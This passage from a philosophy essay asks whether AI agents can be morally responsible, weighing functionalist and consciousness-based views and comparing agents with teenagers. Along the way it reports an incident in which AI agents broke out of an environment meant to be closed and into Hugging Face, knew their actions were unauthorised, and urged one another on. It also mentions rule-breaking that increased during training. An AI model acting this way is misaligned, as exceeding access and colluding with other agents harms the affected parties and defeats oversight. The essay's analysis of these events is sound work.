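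Himma's stronger opponents are functionalists, who think what matters is how a system's states work together, not what it is made of or how it feels. List's argument about companies is functionalist. A functionalist can point out that nobody observes another person's consciousness, and that we judge whether a colleague is responsible by how she responds to reasons. Himma's best reply is that our colleague is built like us, which gives us good grounds for thinking she feels things as we do. We lack those grounds for a language model, which would talk about feelings whether or not it had any, because it learned from the writing of people who do. He could add that a company has conscious people in it, who can feel guilty on its behalf.

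Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that responsibility requires commitments. A woman who promises to repay a loan, for example, understands the promise as hers and can later recognise whether she has kept it. Keshet argues that such commitments require thoughts that mean something *to the thinker*. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks a language model's output is like the thermometer's reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and picks one, often partly at random, and Keshet does not regard random selection as choice.

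Keshet is surely right about randomness. But an operator can turn it off and make the model always pick the most likely continuation, so randomness cannot determine whether the model makes choices. The more important question is whether the model's calculation could amount to weighing reasons. Keshet says it follows statistical patterns instead. But a neuroscientist could describe the woman's decision to repay the loan as cells firing, and that would not show that she had no reason for it. Keshet allows that meaningful thoughts may be entirely physical, so he needs to explain why a brain can have them but a model cannot.

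Part of his explanation is that models learn only to predict the next word in human text, and never learn from their own output. That is no longer a good description of the leading models. OpenAI says it trained the model behind the Hugging Face incident by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the results change its later behaviour. This weakens the argument from how models are trained, though it doesn't show that the model understands anything, since a rat in a maze also learns this way.

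Keshet's best evidence is about conduct. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding. The large swings that Libert and colleagues found fit this well, since an agent whose choice depends on the wording has hardly committed itself to anything. But if inconsistency is the problem, a more consistent model would at least partly overcome it. Keshet would reply that even perfect consistency is only behaviour, and that a system can act as if it had a commitment without having one, but then no experiment could settle the disagreement.

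Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion without relying on claims about an inner life. He treats responsibility as a standing people have within a practice of challenging one another, giving reasons and bearing the consequences if their reasons fail. In his view, no ability could give a model this standing, just as no amount of skill at football makes someone a member of the team. He leaves open whether future institutions could include AI systems in the practice.

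This view faces the same worry as Strawson's, that it seems to make everything depend on the practice, even when the practice is unjust. Fenoglio could reply that Roman slaves, for example, had the standing in practice, even if the law denied it, because they exchanged reasons with other people every day. But then their standing seems to depend on an ability after all, the ability to take part.

The definition does not require consciousness, so it is closer to the functional view, but present AI agents fail it for reasons that Himma and Keshet can also accept. People who disagree about whether responsibility requires consciousness can therefore agree, for now, that these agents are not responsible. Their disagreement would become pressing if an agent applied norms consistently, kept to them under pressure, explained itself truthfully and learned from criticism. A functionalist would then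 consider the agent responsible, while Himma would still think it makes no sense to blame it.

### The comparison with teenagers

The agents at Hugging Face resemble the boy outside the petrol station in some ways. He could explain that morning why robbery is wrong, and some of the agents wrote that what they were doing was unauthorised. He gave in when his friends were watching, and the agents influenced one another's behaviour through their messages. Like the boy, the agent that paused was urged on under time pressure, in its case by another agent. Reasoning well about a rule did not ensure that the boy or the agents followed it.

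AI agents have no age in the relevant sense, so they are not like adolescents who need time to mature. A teenager's age is some evidence of his self-restraint because many teenagers before him have grown up in roughly similar ways. In *Mullin v Richards*, the court could ask what an ordinary fifteen-year-old would have foreseen. There is no similar standard for a two-year-old language model, and a model released this month may be more or less reliable than one released last year.

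A model also has no normal path of growth. If nobody retrains it, it will have the same dispositions in five years, whereas the boy will probably have become more careful without anyone planning it. Retraining can also make a model worse, as the increase in rule-breaking during OpenAI's training run illustrates. One reason to give a teenager another chance is that he is likely to outgrow his recklessness. That reason applies to a model only if its developer is changing it.

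Even the similarity in restraint between teenagers and AI agents may be superficial. Teenagers restrain themselves less when they are excited or afraid of looking like cowards, and nobody has shown that an AI agent is ever in such a state. Its lapses may come from the rewards it received in training, a temperature setting or the wording of an instruction. A quiet room might help a teenager reconsider. Telling an AI agent to calm down might also change its behaviour, but perhaps only because its instructions had changed.

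The number of copies also matters. A court that sentences one sixteen-year-old learns little about the next, whereas a flaw in a model may show up in every copy. A disposition that leads to disaster in one run in 10,000 would then cause about 100 disasters in a million runs. But unlike a parent or teacher, a developer can repair the flaw in all the new copies at once.

Teenagers learn restraint partly through practice, so parents have to let them make some real decisions. A developer can let an AI agent practise first in a closed environment, where its mistakes should harm nobody. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face had started in an environment that was supposed to be closed.
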